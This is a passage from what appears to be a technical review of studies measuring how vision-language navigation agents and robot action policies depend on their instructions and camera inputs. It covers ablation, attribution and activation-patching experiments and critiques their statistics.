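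Makowski and colleagues suggest that the gradients fade over the long path back from the output to the pixels, which would make the maps diffuse, but they did not test this. They also use the same figures to argue that the agents are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. That argument depends on the maps being faithful, so the same figures can't also be used to validate the maps. One could test the maps directly by altering the top 1% of pixels from each map, by some means other than blur, and comparing the changes in the plan.

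For the instructions, they deleted groups of one, three or five words at about 100 decisions and marked the phrase that described the current part of the route, such as "go down the stairs and turn right":

| Agent | Top-ranked word inside the marked phrase | Decisions where every word scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 51% | 32% |
| AwareVLN | 42% | 48% |
| DualVLN | 41% | 20% |
| NaVILA | 34% | 3% |

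In nearly half of AwareVLN's decisions, no deletion changed the plan. Makowski and colleagues infer that the agent could fill in the missing words from the context. The agent may also have been in a place where any sensible instruction leads straight ahead. NaVILA responded to deletions in almost every decision, but its top-ranked word was the least likely to belong to the current part of the route. It also has the lowest published success rate of the four on the full benchmark, about 54% compared with about 65% for the others. An agent can therefore react strongly to missing words and still follow directions less well.

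Another test shows why the scores need to be plotted over time. The researchers moved each agent along the correct route while progressively replacing words in the instruction with their antonyms, from beginning to end. CorrectNav's and DualVLN's later decisions stayed stable until the changes reached later parts of the text, so the part of the instruction that affected their decisions shifted as they moved along the route. NaVILA was sensitive mainly early in the route. AwareVLN's decisions near the end were unstable regardless of how much of the text had changed, and the researchers offer no firm explanation for this.

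The only closed-loop test in this part of the study altered the agents' visual memory, the stored images of what they saw earlier. They blurred a growing share of these images, oldest first, and let the agents navigate:

| Agent | Success, no blur | Half blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56% | 50% | 36% |
| DualVLN | 49% | 44% | 22% |
| AwareVLN | 58% | 49% | 16% |
| NaVILA | 50% | 49% | 14% |

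CorrectNav's plans were sensitive to blurred memory in the open-loop test, yet its success fell the least, while AwareVLN's success fell the most even though its plans were less sensitive. From this, Makowski and colleagues conclude that there is "no apparent correlation" between sensitivity and success, and that success depends more on an agent's ability to recover by using its other inputs.

The contrast is a good illustration but weak evidence. AwareVLN and NaVILA plan fewer actions at a time than the other two agents, and Makowski and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the two groups. AwareVLN and NaVILA can still be compared fairly with each other. AwareVLN was less sensitive and lost 43 points, compared with 36 for NaVILA, but the success rates are consistent with a sample of 134 episodes, and a 7-point difference is within the noise for a sample that size. With only four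 agents, a correlation would also have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Makowski and colleagues also did not run whole episodes with altered instructions, so the link between sensitivity to the goal and success is still untested in these agents.

### Altering one input during one phase

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured the effect on success directly by re-running episodes. They studied OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks, ten each from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. For each task they took one successful episode and divided it into phases wherever the robot's movement changed. For each dimension of the action, scaled by its standard deviation, they compared the average before and after a candidate point $c$:

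$$C(c) = \sqrt{\frac{n_L n_R}{n_L + n_R}}\;\big\lvert \bar a_{\text{before}} - \bar a_{\text{after}}\big\rvert,$$

where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of steps on each side. A value above 5 counts as a change. With 50 steps on each side, this means a shift of more than one standard deviation. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time, so they moved each boundary to the nearest step at which the policy reads its inputs. Most episodes had four or five phases.

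The policy has four inputs: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the arm's own position readings and the instruction. To remove an input during a phase, the researchers replaced it with an average image, an average reading or an empty instruction. The robot then reran the whole episode from the same initial state. After the change, the images it received showed the results of its altered movements instead of repeating those from the original episode.

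The simplest score removes one input in one phase and records the drop in success. Like knockout, it misses inputs that have a backup. If the robot needs to read its instruction in either the first or the second phase, removing it from one of them changes nothing, and both phases score zero. Kim and Park therefore average over many combinations. They start with every input removed in every phase and restore them one at a time in random order. For a block $b$, meaning one input in one phase, the score is

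$$\hat\phi_b = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[V\big(P_\ell \cup \{b\}\big) - V\big(P_\ell\big)\Big],$$

where $P_\ell$ contains the blocks already restored in order $\ell$, and $V$ is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the example, each phase now gets half the credit. They used 128 orders, so a task with five phases and four inputs takes 2,688 episodes. Trying every combination would take about a million.

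In the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task, the instruction contributed most in the early phases, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern over time with a different intervention, removing learned features from the activations of GR00T N1.5 during part of an episode. On the Goal suite, removing them early lowered success from 100% to 73%, as much as removing them throughout, while removing them in the middle or at the end left success at 92% or higher. The features were not specific to the instruction, so this shows only that early decisions matter more in general.

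To compare the scores, Kim and Park removed the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success. They also did the reverse, keeping only those blocks and measuring how much success remained. Higher is better in both columns:

| Ranking | Removing top blocks | Keeping only top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average over combinations | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
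| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The one-step score in the third row did much better than chance, so the immediate change in the action contains a good deal of information about what the robot needs. The average over combinations did better than the one-step score on both tests, and the confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. On the first test, however, the average was not clearly better than removing one block at a time.

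The comparison somewhat favours the closed-loop scores because they come from the same initial states and replacements as the test and, like the test, measure success. The ranking also mixes all four inputs, so it doesn't show how well the one-step score measures dependence on the instruction in particular. Kim and Park tested one policy with one reference episode per task, and a different successful episode could have different phases.

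They also tracked the gripper's path after removing an input early on. For each task, they looked at pairs of an early and a later block that seemed able to stand in for each other. In 62.5% of these pairs, the later input helped rescue the task although the arm did not return to its original path. This rate is high partly because of how they chose the pairs. But in control pairs with almost no such interaction, the arm moved back towards its original path half of the time, so a return to the path doesn't show that the later input made up for the missing one. Measuring how far the path moves under a new goal therefore can't replace measuring the success rate, or vice versa.

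### When the outcome hardly depends on the instruction

An agent can respond internally to its instruction in every episode and still succeed almost as often without it. Grant and colleagues tested several policies with the correct instruction and with an empty one:

| Policy | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
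| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed its instruction in the Object suite, where the scene reveals the task, but failed most Goal tasks without one. All four policies lost more success in the Goal suite than in the Object suite, so a single figure for "how much the policy uses language" would be misleading. The policies also differ widely within the Object suite. The success rate of a fifth policy, SmolVLA, fell from 89% to zero there, possibly because an empty instruction was so unfamiliar that the policy stopped working altogether. One-word and nonsense instructions had the same effect in a few trials.

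Grant and colleagues report that simple classifiers could use a policy's late layers to identify what kind of instruction it had received with more than 99% accuracy. Part of this task is easy because one of the kinds was an empty instruction. The result shows that information from the text reaches the late layers, but not that the policies understood the goal. Yet π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 episodes when instructed not to.

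The instruction's effect can disappear at several points between the activations and the outcome. The later layers may not use the part of the activation that differs, or the action may change too little to matter. If a gripper can grasp an object from anywhere within 1 cm, an instruction that moves it by 3 mm clearly changes the action but not whether the grasp succeeds. The agent may also correct a larger change later, or get the same information from the scene. In such cases, gradients, patching at a single step and classifiers can all correctly detect the instruction in the network even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

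Grant and colleagues go further and argue that vision dominates the choice of action. One of their main experiments recorded activations from π0.5's vision-language model during successful episodes. They then ran the policy with an empty instruction and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step, in 50 episodes per suite:

| Suite | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Empty, with recorded activations |
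|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% | 6% | 80% |
| Object | 92% | 22% | 70% |
| Spatial | 88% | 62% | 78% |

The recorded activations restored most of the lost success in the first two suites, while the gain in the Spatial suite could be due to chance. But the activations came from episodes with the correct instruction, so they contain the goal as well as the scene. Putting them back also supplies the missing instruction, so the experiment can't show that vision alone was enough.

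Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they replaced each Goal instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, π0.5 completed 12 of 150 episodes. They then overwrote only the activations at the instruction's positions, using average activations recorded under the true instruction. The policy completed 137 episodes, compared with 139 when given the true instruction. With activations from another task's instruction, it completed 2. In this suite, the outcome therefore depends heavily on what the network stores at the instruction's positions. To isolate the contribution of vision, the experimenter would have to record the activations under an empty or different instruction and inject those.

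Even a closed-loop measurement can miss the goal's effect if it records the wrong thing. Grant and colleagues changed the object's name in the instruction, found no significant change in π0.5's final gripper position, and concluded that the policy does not use the name to decide where to go. But every task in the Object suite ends at the basket, so the final position should be about the same whichever item the robot picks up. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, a new name usually changed where π0.5's gripper first closed.

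Comparing whole paths has its own difficulties. When Grant and colleagues injected another task's activations into π0.5's action expert, they compared the robot's movement with both the injected task and the instructed one. In 24 episodes of long tasks, the direction of individual actions was closer to the injected task 96% of the time, but the shape of the whole path was closer to it only 46% of the time. They attribute the gap to episodes that the injection cut short, since a short path looks more like the shorter of the two tasks. In the Goal suite, where episodes are shorter, the two measures were closer, at 99% and 91%.
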